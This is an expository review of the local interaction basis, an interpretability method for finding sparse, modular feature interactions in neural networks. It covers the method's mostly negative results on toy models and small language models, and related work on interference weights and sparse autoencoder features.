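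In a linear layer, the Jacobian is the same for every input, and this rotation always connects each feature to a single feature in the next layer. In a nonlinear layer, the Jacobian varies with the input, because a ReLU neuron that is off passes on no change, so the best directions for one input may be poor for another. The singular vectors of the stacked matrix are a compromise between inputs. The researchers call this choice a guess and have not proved that it gives the sparsest interactions.

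### Working backwards from the output

The Jacobian in step 4 refers to the next layer's features, so LIB has to know those features first. It therefore begins at the last layer and works backwards. The last layer has no next layer, so LIB only centres its activations and rotates them to their principal components, without whitening them:

C = U H

LIB then uses these output features to compute the Jacobian for the preceding layer, and repeats this step back to the first layer. Each layer's features are scaled by their effect on what follows, so a direction that affects only unimportant features of the next layer also gets a small singular value.

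The original version, which the researchers now call the global interaction basis, skips the recursion and uses the derivatives of the last layer's features with respect to each layer. The other steps are the same. LIB uses neighbouring layers because it aims to make the interactions between those layers sparse, and because using them takes less computation.

The global basis follows more directly from the theory. The effect of a weight on an output is the product of the sending neuron's activation and the output's gradient at the receiving neuron. The Hessian of the behavioural loss, which describes how the loss curves as the weights change, averages products of these effects over the data. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that activations and gradients are independent of each other across inputs, and that each of the Hessian's main directions involves weights from only one layer. The Hessian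 then splits into a part that depends only on activations and a part that depends only on gradients. If either part is zero along some direction, the weights can change in some way without changing the loss to second order, and the basis drops that direction.

They describe both as strong assumptions. The first can't be exactly true in a ReLU network, where the activations determine which neurons are on and therefore which gradients are zero. Neither version of the basis removes the freedom that comes from synchronised neurons.

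The global basis does meet the main requirement from the previous section. Any invertible linear change to a layer's coordinates, with a compensating change to the next weights, leaves the basis the same apart from the signs of its axes. Whitening undoes the change except for a rotation, and the eigenvectors in the next step undo the rotation. LIB has the same property because its recursion starts from the network's output, which such changes don't affect. The one exception is when eigenvalues are equal. If x₁ and x₂ in the two-chain network had equal variances, every pair of perpendicular output directions would qualify as principal components, and LIB might return two chains that each mix x₁ and x₂.

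In transformers, a token's features can depend on every earlier token, so computing the Jacobian exactly takes a backward pass through the layer for every feature at every position. A text of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 passes for each feature. LIB instead gives each position a random sign, sums the feature's signed values over all positions, and runs one backward pass on the sum. The errors come from products between different positions, which cancel on average because the signs are independent. MLP layers handle each token separately, so there are no such products and the result is exact.

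### What an edge measures

Once each layer has its features, LIB measures how strongly each feature affects each feature in the next layer. It uses integrated gradients, a method for dividing a quantity among the variables that produced it. For input x, the share of the next layer's feature i that comes from feature j is

A_ij(x) = f̂_j(x) · ∫₀¹ (∂F_i/∂z_j at z = α f̂(x)) dα

F is the function that turns one layer's features into the next layer's, and F_i is its ith output. The integral averages the derivative as all the features scale up together from zero (α = 0) to their actual values (α = 1).

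Suppose F is the product of two features, z₁z₂, whose values are 2 and 3. The derivative with respect to z₁ is z₂, which rises from 0 to 3 along the path and averages 1.5, so the share of z₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Likewise, the share of z₂ is 3 × 1 = 3, and the two shares add up to F's full value of 6. Under ablation, setting either feature to zero removes all 6, so the two effects add up to 12, twice the value of F.

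A ReLU layer with its biases folded into its weights is linear along the path from zero, so its derivative is constant there and evaluating it once replaces the integral. The researchers do the same for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, but the result is only approximate.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post by members of the LIB team, defends the choice of integrated gradients with five requirements:

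- Networks that compute the same function get the same shares.
- The shares add up to the value they explain.
- A variable that has no effect gets no share.
- The shares of a weighted sum are the weighted sums of the shares.
- If we rotate the coordinates so that the activation vector lies along one axis, that axis gets the whole share.

The first four allow any method that averages derivatives along steadily rising paths from the baseline. The fifth allows only the straight path, which gives integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, present four different sets of axioms, each satisfied only by integrated gradients.

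These proofs are convincing only if one accepts their requirements. One reader of the post doubted that shares need to add up to the total, or that the derivative near zero should matter when no real activations are there. Apollo Research also leaves open which baseline the path should start from. Zero is arbitrary once the biases are folded in. If the path starts from the average activation, the shares no longer add up from layer to layer, because putting one layer's average through the network usually doesn't give the next layer's average.

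Integrated gradients are faster to compute than pairwise ablations. In a layer with 768 features, ablating every pair would take about 590,000 forward passes, whereas integrated gradients need 768 backward passes for each step of the integral.

The shares differ from input to input, but the graph needs one number for each edge. LIB uses the root mean square:

E_ij = √(average over inputs of A_ij(x)²)

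A plain average would let positive and negative shares cancel. If feature j raises feature i by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average is 0 but the root mean square is 1. Squaring also gives more weight to rare, strong interactions, which matters in language models because most features are absent most of the time. A share of 10 on one input in a hundred gives an edge of 1, the same as a share of 1 on every input. However, edges no longer add up to the value they explain, as the shares on a single input do.

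### How many edges does the network need?

LIB is supposed to make interactions sparse, which the researchers test with edge ablation. Edge ablation removes a single interaction, whereas removing a node affects every feature that depends on it. To remove the edge from feature j to feature i, they run the layer once with feature j set to zero and keep only the value of feature i. They run it again with feature j intact and keep all the other values. They then pass the combined values to the rest of the network.

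To test a whole layer, the researchers remove as many of its smallest edges as they can while keeping the network's accuracy or loss within a chosen limit. A binary search takes about 10 to 20 attempts to find how many edges must remain. A basis that needs fewer edges has sparser interactions.

This number may be larger than necessary. If an edge's size is a poor guide to its importance, the procedure removes an important edge early and has to stop, when a better order might have let it remove many more. Setting features to zero can also give the next layer inputs unlike any it received in training, so part of the damage may come from the test itself.

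Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, used the same method to build a benchmark for the features of sparse autoencoders. They rank edges by root-mean-square integrated gradients and remove the weakest first. They then plot how far the model's predictions shift against the number of remaining edges, rather than setting a single limit, and use the area under this curve as the score. They report both the raw area and the area divided by the number of possible edges, since either can mislead. Adding features that are never active improves the divided score, while a small dictionary with dense connections can do well on the raw one. Their warning also applies to any comparison between two bases with different numbers of features.

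### From edges to modules

To find modules, LIB uses the logarithmic rule to give each edge of size E the weight log(E/ε), then runs the Leiden algorithm on the weighted graph. The constant ε is now the size of the smallest edge that the network needs to keep its accuracy high, as found by edge ablation, so an edge of that size has a weight of 0.

The logarithm makes the search for modules stricter. Suppose two features in one layer each have an edge of weight 1 to their own partner in the next layer and an edge of weight 0.1 to the other's partner. If each feature and its partner form a group, Q is 0.41 for the raw edges. Dividing the weights by an ε of 0.01 and taking base-10 logarithms gives 2 and 1, and Q falls to 0.17.

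Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to measure how many nodes one would have to remove to disconnect two modules, which is slightly different from Q. This fits the theory better because each variable that one module reads from another is a single constraint, however many neurons read it. If 50 features in module B read one variable from module A, removing one node disconnects the modules even though 50 edges run between them. Finding this number takes too much computation, so the researchers used Q on the logarithmic edges and described the result as a proof of concept.

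### No more features than dimensions

LIB assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Multiplying a layer's activations by C can rotate, stretch and drop directions, but it cannot produce more independent directions than the layer has. If two neurons represent three features at 120 degrees to each other, LIB can produce at most two nodes for them, and at least one node will mix features.

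According to Apollo Research, where most of the team worked, the researchers made this assumption because they wanted to start with the simplest version of the theory and make a bet independent of other work in the field, much of which was on superposition. They thought it possible that features are merely rotated away from the neurons, and acknowledged intermediate cases in which only some subspaces of a layer are in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a basis that doesn't rely on the two independence assumptions about the Hessian may have to be overcomplete.

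LIB's features also have to be uncorrelated across the dataset, because whitening removes all correlations and the later steps don't bring them back. Real features are often correlated. For example, texts in French mention Paris more often than other texts do, so if a network represents both properties, they can't both be LIB features. At least one LIB axis will combine the two, even if the layer has more dimensions than features.

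## What did the local interaction basis find?

Bushnaq and colleagues tested LIB in May 2024 on two toy tasks, modular addition and image classification, and on two language models, comparing it throughout with principal components. LIB adds its Jacobian step to the principal components, so any advantage over this baseline must come from that step. Principal components are a weak baseline, though, because SAEs already gave more interpretable features than any other method. Judging by eye, the researchers thought SAE features were easier to interpret than LIB's.

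### Modular addition

The first task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five one-layer transformers on this task, each from a different random starting point (seed), and all five learned to answer every example correctly.

This is a good test because researchers already knew how small transformers tend to solve the task. They treat the numbers as positions on a clock face with 113 hours. For some frequency k, the network computes waves such as cos(2πk(x + y)/113) and gives each candidate answer a a score proportional to

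cos(2πk(x + y − a)/113)

The score is highest when a is the right answer. With a single frequency, the second-best answer scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1, so networks add up the scores from several frequencies, and few wrong answers score high on all of them. A network can do most of the computation for each frequency separately, so the researchers hoped to find a module for each one. They could also check what each feature represents, because a Fourier transform splits any activation into waves of known frequency.

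LIB was better than principal components at leaving out directions that the network doesn't use. Just before the output, many principal components had no effect on the answer, but this is trivial to avoid by computing the components after the final weight matrix instead. The layer between attention and the MLP is a fairer test. The researchers checked the first 25 features there in each network and counted those with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. They report about 14 among the principal components (the ones they list add up to 15) and 3 among the LIB features. Six of the irrelevant principal components came from one network, and they call the count a rough measure.

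However, LIB features were no purer than principal components. The table shows how many of the ten most important features in each layer have more than 90% of their variance explained by a single wave.

| Basis | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| Principal components | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 |

LIB leads by 74 to 68 overall, but only because of seed 4. Over the other four networks it trails by 61 to 63.

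The researchers removed as many interaction edges as they could while keeping 99.9% accuracy. LIB needed fewer edges than principal components across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three. In the seed-0 network, LIB needed 133 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP. The global version of the basis needed 131 and 82, so switching to neighbouring layers made little difference.

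The search for modules worked in one network, which the researchers chose because it was the simplest of the five. They ran Leiden with a resolution of 0.5 instead of the default of 1, which favours larger groups, and the modules mostly matched the network's frequencies, the most important of which were 49, 38 and 36. The modules in the other four networks were less clear-cut, and the researchers concluded that their procedure doesn't find modules reliably. Tuning the resolution is also a problem, because 0.5 can be checked against the known frequencies here, but nobody knows in advance which features belong together in a language model.

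### Image classifiers

The image classifiers were five MLPs with two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They classified 46.6% to 48.4% of test images correctly, compared with 41% for a logistic regression on the raw pixels and 87% for a basic convolutional network. Networks this weak probably rely on simple cues such as hue and brightness.

LIB had its clearest success here. It needed fewer edges than principal components did between every pair of layers in all five networks. Two hidden layers of 60 neurons have 3,600 possible edges between them, but about 25 edges per pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

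LIB also isolated the distinction between animals and vehicles, the two groups that make up the CIFAR-10 classes. In each layer, including the input pixels, a single LIB direction accounted for almost all of the separation between the two groups. Thick edges connected these directions into a path through the network, the closest thing to a module in the image classifiers. The same distinction was spread over several principal components.

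The researchers scored the directions by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The network scored 0.946 when they added up its output probabilities for animals and for vehicles, and the single LIB direction in the final layer scored 0.932.

The label "animal or vehicle" explained only 54% of the variance along the direction, so the direction might also have had another function. To test this, the researchers replaced its value on each image with the average value for that image's true group, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. We would expect about this increase if the direction controls the distinction. The network originally put 88.2% of images in the right group and 47.6% in the right class, so it chose the right class for about 54% of the images it grouped correctly.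 If the images it misgrouped are no harder than the rest, correcting every group should raise overall accuracy to about 54%. The replacement also removed the other 46% of the variance, so that part can't have mattered much.

### Language models

GPT-2 Small and TinyStories-1M were both small models by 2024 standards. GPT-2 Small, released by OpenAI in 2019, has 85 million parameters, 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. TinyStories-1M, trained on simple children's stories, has 1 million parameters, 8 layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions.

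The first four LIB directions examined in the middle of GPT-2 Small all track a token's position in the text. One detects the first token, one grows steadily with position, and two rise and fall in waves. Position explains around 97% of the variance in these directions. But principal components gave very similar features, so the Jacobian step wasn't needed to find them.

Other directions made much less sense. Feature 105 responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Nugent" and "Tupperware", but also to text that didn't fit the pattern. Feature 109's strongest responses were mostly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, with some to surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained its moderate responses. The researchers also picked three features at random. Two had no clear meaning, and the third responded negatively to words about watching,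 but this didn't explain its other activations. They judged LIB features to be about as hard to interpret as principal components.

The interaction graph reflected some known facts about GPT-2. The feature for the first position had the strongest effect on the node for the normalising quantity, which fits the unusually large activation vector that GPT-2 gives the first token. Two of the position features had strong edges to most of the attention layer's outputs, as expected, since attention often depends on position. The other edges across attention and MLP layers were dense, and the researchers could not make sense of them.

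They then removed edges until the loss rose by 0.1, which lowers the probability that the model gives to the correct next token by about 10% in geometric mean. They acknowledge that this increase is large and the threshold arbitrary. In GPT-2 Small, they could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in either basis. They could remove slightly more with LIB than with principal components in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy.

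Even with 95% of its edges removed, the graph is still too dense to read. Two layers of 768 features have about 590,000 possible edges between them. If 5% to 20% of them remain, each feature still depends on 38 to 154 features in the previous layer on average. In the image classifiers, only about 25 edges connected two layers.

In TinyStories-1M, LIB gave sparser interactions than principal components in every attention and MLP layer. This might be because the model is smaller, or because the researchers could use more data, computing its Jacobians on 10 million tokens compared with 512,000 for GPT-2 Small. They did not rerun GPT-2 Small with more data because even raising the share of removable edges from 80% to 90% would have fallen well short of what they needed. The global version of the basis gave similar results on TinyStories-1M.

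Bushnaq and colleagues found no evidence of modules in the interaction graphs of either language model. They give no modularity score for these graphs and no comparison with shuffled ones, so the finding is weaker than a measured absence of modules. They saw no separate parts in the graphs, but the graphs were too dense to interpret. Their search for modules had also been unreliable on modular addition, where the answer was known.

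### How the researchers explained it

In the companion paper, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed that a representation without the network's redundant degrees of freedom would probably be easier to interpret. LIB was meant to give features that are more interpretable than principal components and interact much more sparsely. It partly met these goals on the toy networks and met neither on the language models. The team summarized the work as "mostly a negative result".

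The researchers speculate that LIB failed because it allows no more features than a layer has dimensions. If a language model's layers represent features in superposition, each LIB axis would mix several features and have the connections of all of them. The axes would then be hard to interpret and the interaction graph dense, as the researchers observed.

The pattern of successes fits this explanation. Superposition is useful for features that are absent from most inputs. Most properties of a text, such as whether it mentions Paris, are rare in this way. But the features that LIB handled well are always relevant, because every modular addition problem contains two numbers, every CIFAR-10 image shows an animal or a vehicle, and every token has a position. A network therefore gains little by putting them in superposition. This evidence is only circumstantial, because the researchers never ran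 a version of LIB that allows more features than dimensions.

A reader of the team's post suggested another possible cause, the softmax function that attention uses to weight tokens. When one token dominates, small changes in the attention scores have almost no effect, so gradients could miss an important connection. Someone replied that they doubted this because gradients taken along a whole path from a baseline had given similar results, and attributed the problem to sparse, overcomplete representations instead.

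### Later work on similar bases

No other group appears to have published a replication of LIB. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the researchers' explanation. It dropped the limit on the number of features but kept the aim of sparse interactions. Farnik and colleagues trained one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, with a penalty on the derivatives that link the two sets of features. On the Pythia language models, the penalty made these links much sparser than those between ordinary SAEs, and the SAEs rebuilt the activations only slightly less well. The features were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs.

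The penalty might create sparse links whatever the network does, so Farnik and colleagues repeated the procedure on transformers with random weights. The links there were far less sparse, which suggests that training produces some of the structure. This supports the view that LIB failed because it had too few features. But the method covers one MLP layer at a time, whereas LIB was meant to map whole networks.

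Two papers from 2026 use LIB's Jacobian step, or something close to it, for other purposes. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studies a network trained on particle physics data. Like LIB, it averages JᵀJ over inputs, where J is the Jacobian for each input. It then uses the eigenvectors to rank directions by their effect on the network's output, and keeps only directions that also appear in a separate sample of the data. LIB's researchers did not report a check like this, which would have shown how much of the GPT-2 Small basis was due to the small sample.

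*Shaped SAEs* (2026) applies the Jacobian before training an SAE on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B language model, so that the SAE uses its capacity for directions that matter later in the network. This resembles the version of LIB for overcomplete features that Bushnaq and colleagues had hoped to build next. Unlike LIB, it averages the Jacobians without squaring them, so positive and negative effects can cancel.

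### What the group did next

Apollo Research kept its goal but stopped looking for modular structure in activations. Its January 2025 post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* still held that the ideal description of a network is a graph of features with as few edges as possible and separate modules for circuits that do different things. It argued that studying each layer's activations in isolation tends to reveal structure in the data that the network may not use. The post lists combining activations with gradients, as LIB did, among the better approaches. But it doubted that any public technique, in its basic form, could handle all the problems it described, and said that Apollo Research was now trying to split up the weights directly.

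*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) appeared the same month as that work, and four of its five authors had also worked on LIB. Their method writes a network's parameters as a sum of components, of which only a few should matter for any one input. One reason they give for decomposing parameters instead of activations is that even if a method finds features that are rarely active, the connections between those features are not guaranteed to be sparse. They tested the method only on toy models, where it recovered features from superposition.

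Bushnaq and Braun later moved to Goodfire, another interpretability company, where they and Lee Sharkey published a successor that needs less compute and is less fragile, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025). By May 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) had extended this work to a small language model, including its attention layers. Stefan Heimersheim, who led the writing of the LIB paper, has since studied transformers trained to have mostly zero weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), 12% to 31% of the weights had a single short description of their function.

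## Does low modularity describe the network or the method?

LIB revealed no modules in GPT-2 Small or TinyStories-1M. The networks may simply be less modular than researchers hoped, but several faults in the method could have given the same result:

- Each layer may represent more features than LIB has directions, so that every node mixes several features.
- The sample of text may have been too small to find the right directions.
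- Averaging over many inputs may have turned many sparse graphs into one dense graph.
- The search for groups may have missed modules that the graph contained.

More than one of these explanations can be true. The density of the graphs doesn't settle the question, because a dense graph can still be modular. Suppose GPT-2 Small's 768 features per layer fall into ten groups of about 77, and each feature links to every feature of its own group in the next layer and to no others. The modules would be separate, yet the graph would have 10% of all possible edges, within the 5% to 20% that Bushnaq and colleagues had to keep.

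### Small samples and averages

LIB chose GPT-2 Small's directions using Jacobians from only 500 texts. A topic that comes up in one text in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing in such a sample. If it doesn't appear, the Jacobians contain no information about how the network uses the features for that topic. But the small sample is probably not the main cause of the low modularity, because the researchers also found no modules in TinyStories-1M, where the Jacobians came from 50,000 texts. Checking would take fairly little compute. The Jacobians for GPT-2 Small took about 24 GPU-hours, so using as many tokens as for TinyStories-1M would take about 470.

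Averaging is a more serious problem, because LIB builds one graph for the whole dataset. Suppose each input uses a random 1% of the edges. After n inputs, the share of edges used at least once is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 inputs and 95% after 300. The pooled graph is therefore almost complete, even though each input's graph is sparse. Taking the root mean square doesn't help, because if every edge has a strength of 1 when an input uses it and 0 otherwise, they all have a root mean square of 0.1 and there are no weak edges to remove. This is an extreme case, since real networks must reuse some edges more than others.

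Pooling can also hide modules when the connections change with the input. Suppose features a₁ and a₂ feed b₁ and b₂ in the next layer. On half of the inputs, a₁ feeds b₁ and a₂ feeds b₂, and on the other half, a₁ feeds b₂ and a₂ feeds b₁. Each input's graph has two separate chains and a Q of 0.5. In the pooled graph, all four edges are equally strong, and no partition has a Q above 0.

There is some evidence that different inputs use different parts of a language model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked the MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. In the median case, only 3.9% of the neurons in an example's circuit appeared in at least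 half of the task's circuits. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of SAE features were only slightly more consistent. A graph pooled over the examples would therefore combine many different circuits. But because each circuit always includes 10% of the neurons, some of them may hardly matter, and we would expect those to vary between examples anyway.

Studying one input at a time can instead make a network look more modular than it is. For any single input, the singular vectors of the network's Jacobian give the sparsest possible interactions, with each feature linked to at most one feature in the next layer. If researchers chose new coordinates for each input, every network would look like a set of separate chains. A fair comparison has to keep the features fixed across inputs and let only the edges vary.

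### Faults in the search for groups

LIB's search for groups found clear modules in only one of the five modular addition networks. The features may partly explain this, since Bushnaq and colleagues noted that last-layer features don't need to have a single frequency. But maximising Q can also return the wrong groups, as network scientists have known for years.

Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, give the example of a ring of 30 cliques. Each clique has five nodes, all linked to one another, and a single edge joins it to the next clique. The obvious modules are the cliques, which give a Q of 0.876, but grouping neighbouring cliques in pairs gives 0.888. In a large graph, two small groups would share less than one edge by chance, so merging them raises Q even if only a single edge joins them.

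In a graph with L edges, maximizing modularity (Q) can merge two modules joined by a single edge if each has fewer than about √(L/2) edges inside it. For a graph with a million edges, that is about 700. Modules that share more edges with the rest of the graph can merge even if they are much larger, up to a quarter of all the edges. A single spurious edge can therefore be enough to merge two modules. *Community detection in graphs* (2009), a review of the field, calls Q extremely sensitive to individual connections.

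*Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) reports that suitable edge weights can make the resolution much finer. LIB's logarithm makes it coarser. Suppose the edges inside the cliques have weight 1 and the edges between them have weight 0.1. With these raw weights, Q is higher for separate cliques than for pairs as long as the ring has fewer than 202 cliques. LIB's logarithm, with an ε of 0.01, changes the weights to 2 and 1 and lowers this limit to 42 cliques.

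Adjusting the resolution setting is the usual remedy, but it does not always work. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) showed that a low resolution tends to merge small groups and a high one tends to split large groups. When the groups vary enough in size, no setting avoids both errors. In some of the paper's test graphs, modularity maximization missed the planted groups at every setting, although other methods found them easily. On modular addition, Bushnaq and colleagues had to lower the resolution to get clear modules, which suggests that the default setting was splitting them.

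Some other scores do not have the resolution limit. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) reports a proof that the constant Potts model, which Shilov and colleagues used on Llama's neurons, is free of it in a precise sense. Whether the Potts model merges two groups depends on how densely they are linked, not on the size of the rest of the graph. The researcher still has to choose the density threshold for merging.

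Q can also be high when there are no modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy warn that a Q value is meaningless until one compares it with the Q of a random graph of the same size, which can be very high. They also show that a connected network with L edges can have a Q of at most 1 − 2/√L. A ring of 10,000 nodes, each linked only to its two neighbours, reaches this maximum of 0.98 when we cut it into 100 equal segments, even though every node is in the same position. Shifting all the cuts by one node gives a different partition with the same score, so there are 100 equally good answers, and an algorithm will return one of them arbitrarily. The ring of cliques has a similar ambiguity, since there are two ways to pair up neighbours.

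Q can also overstate the modularity of layered networks. The random graph behind Q allows any node to link to any other (*An Approach for Detecting Dynamic Communities in Social Networks*, 2022), but edges in an interaction graph run only between adjacent layers. Suppose a network has 13 layers, and every feature links equally to every feature in the next layer. This network has no division of labour, yet grouping its layers into blocks of 3, 3, 3 and 4 gives a Q of 0.50, because the random graph has many edges between distant layers and the real one has none. If the null model instead shuffles the edges separately between each pair of adjacent layers, the expected and actual weights are equal and the score is 0.

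These faults can raise or lower the score, so they don't explain LIB's null result by themselves. But they would make a search based on Q weak evidence for or against modularity.

### Interference weights

Allowing more features than dimensions would remove LIB's main restriction, but superposition also creates spurious links between features. Suppose each of the three features at 120 degrees in two neurons has its own ReLU neuron to read it in the next layer. When only one feature is present, the network works as three separate chains. But each feature has a weight of −0.5 to each of the other two readers as well as a weight of 1 to its own, so the graph has nine edges instead of three. If each feature and its reader form a group, Q is 0.17 for this graph, compared with 0.67 for three separate chains.

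*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied such links in small networks. The paper calls them interference weights because they are essentially noise. They exist only because the features share dimensions, and they don't improve the loss and may worsen it. In one experiment, the network had to reproduce known connections among 128 features, arranged in eight separate blocks, through a layer of only 16 dimensions. The real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so dropping the small weights would not separate the two.

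Another of their networks had two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were large and negative. This fits Huang and Hahn's observation that mutually exclusive features can overlap with little interference. These large weights are a problem for a modularity score, because some of the strongest edges in a graph of absolute weights may join features that never interact on real inputs.

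In toy models, researchers can remove much of the interference. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used a version of the network with 128 features and learned a ranking of the weights between them. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the intact network.

The results are less encouraging for a language model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They calculated all the direct weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million. They scored each weight's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's predictions. For a sample of the weights, they also measured helpfulness, meaning how much removing the weight raises the loss.

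Many large weights were interference. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But performance was much worse when only 1% of the weights were kept, which is about as many as the original model has parameters. About half of the sampled weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimated that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness and 13.6% account for 99%. These estimates ignore the effects of removing many weights at once.

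This is evidence that a larger set of features alone would not have made LIB's graphs sparse. The transcoder had 16 times as many features as the residual stream had dimensions, and the graph was still dense after the researchers removed most of the interference. They blame the choice of features more than the network, and suggest that the same model might be sparse in a different basis. That is possible, since some of their transcoder's features were polysemantic, but they haven't found such a basis yet.

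Giving more weight to links between features that are often active together is a way to reduce interference that takes less compute. *Circuit Insights* (2025) warns that the adjusted weights can differ greatly from the original ones and depend on the dataset. This partly brings back the problem with clustering by correlation, since an interference weight grows if its two features merely occur together, like the dates and amounts on invoices.

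### Parts that many computations share

Some of the density probably does come from the networks themselves, including the edges from GPT-2 Small's position features and from its normalisation node, which rescales every feature after it.

However, a shared input can lower Q without making the rest of the network any less modular. Ten modules that don't interact, each with an internal edge weight of 10, have a Q of 0.9. If we add one position feature that links to every module with a weight of 5, the best Q falls to 0.58. Leiden has to put every node in exactly one group. The best partition puts the position feature in one of the ten modules, and all ten choices give the same Q. Removing the position feature would separate the modules again, so the network is still almost perfectly modular by the node-removal measure that Bushnaq and colleagues originally wanted.

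Li and Subramani found much broader sharing when they built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks instead of neurons. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Of the three shared attention heads, one mostly attended to the token that marks the start of the text. Only addition had a clearly separate part. Removing the components that only its circuit used reduced its accuracy by 95%, compared with 25% for the other tasks.

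This sharing also depends on the method. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so different tasks can use the same block without using the same neurons. With circuits of individual neurons, the gap between removing a task's own circuit and removing another's was 29.4 points. Li and Subramani compared two attribution methods, which estimate each component's importance, and changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit, while one method's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

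### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

The most direct test is to run the whole procedure on networks with known modules. Olah and colleagues' network with eight planted blocks would be a good start, because it also has superposition and interference. If a procedure can't recover those blocks, its failure to find modules in a language model is weak evidence that there are none. The planted modules should also vary in size and share some parts. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) describes a toy network that learns to output weighted sums of its inputs using circuits that share weights.

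Comparing a score with those of matched null models would show whether it is higher than chance. For an interaction graph, each null model would be a copy with the edges shuffled separately between each pair of layers, keeping each feature's total incoming and outgoing weight, and the full search would be repeated on every copy. The 13-layer network with equal edges would score 0.50 both before and after shuffling, showing that its score comes only from its depth. Repeating the search on the original graph would show whether the groups are stable or one of many equally good answers.

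Researchers can also compare networks that differ only in their random seed. When Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, only the real weights agreed between the copies, not the interference weights. Modules that appear in both copies are therefore less likely to come from interference. The test isn't conclusive because two networks sometimes learn the same arrangement of overlapping features, so their interference weights agree too. In a language model, the test also requires matching the features of one copy to those of the other.

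One could test the effect of averaging by fixing a set of features, building a graph for each input and comparing these graphs with the pooled graph. If the single-input graphs are much more modular than their shuffled copies and the pooled graph isn't, averaging is hiding the modules. Pooling only inputs of the same kind, such as program code, would show how quickly the structure disappears.

Finally, one could remove the position features and the normalisation node from the graph and search for modules again. If clear modules appear, the network has modules that share a few common inputs. If none appear, even on single inputs and with a procedure that recovers planted modules from superposition, the network itself is much more likely to have few modules, at least among the features that the researchers chose.

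## Do sparse autoencoder and transcoder features form modules?

LIB cannot give a layer more features than it has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders can, so their features are natural candidates for the nodes of an interaction graph. Their dictionaries list features but not the links between them, so a researcher looking for modules has to decide what links two features. There are four common choices.

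| Two features are linked if | What the link depends on | What a tightly linked group contains |
|---|---|---|
| They fire on the same text | Network, dictionary and choice of text | Features for things that occur together |
| They have similar directions in activation space | Network and dictionary | Features that later layers can hardly tell apart |
| The weights allow one to affect the other | Network and dictionary | Features wired to one another |
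| One affected the other on a given prompt | Network, dictionary and prompt | Part of the computation on that prompt |

Only the last two choices measure interaction, which defines a module. Features can fire together without affecting each other, as features for dates and amounts may do on invoices. Links based on weights avoid this problem but include the interference weights discussed in the previous section. Most studies have therefore used firing patterns, which take little computation to measure, or effects on single prompts.

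### Features that fire together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared links between SAE features based on firing with links based on direction in Gemma-2-2B. They ran 50,000 documents through an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 12, counted two features as firing together if both fired in the same block of 256 tokens, and grouped the features by spectral clustering. With two groups, one was active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

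They clustered the features again by the similarity of their directions, and the two partitions agreed 954 standard deviations more than they did with shuffled group labels. A classifier could also predict a feature's group from its direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. These figures rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how closely the partitions match, because with thousands of features even weak agreement is many standard deviations from chance.

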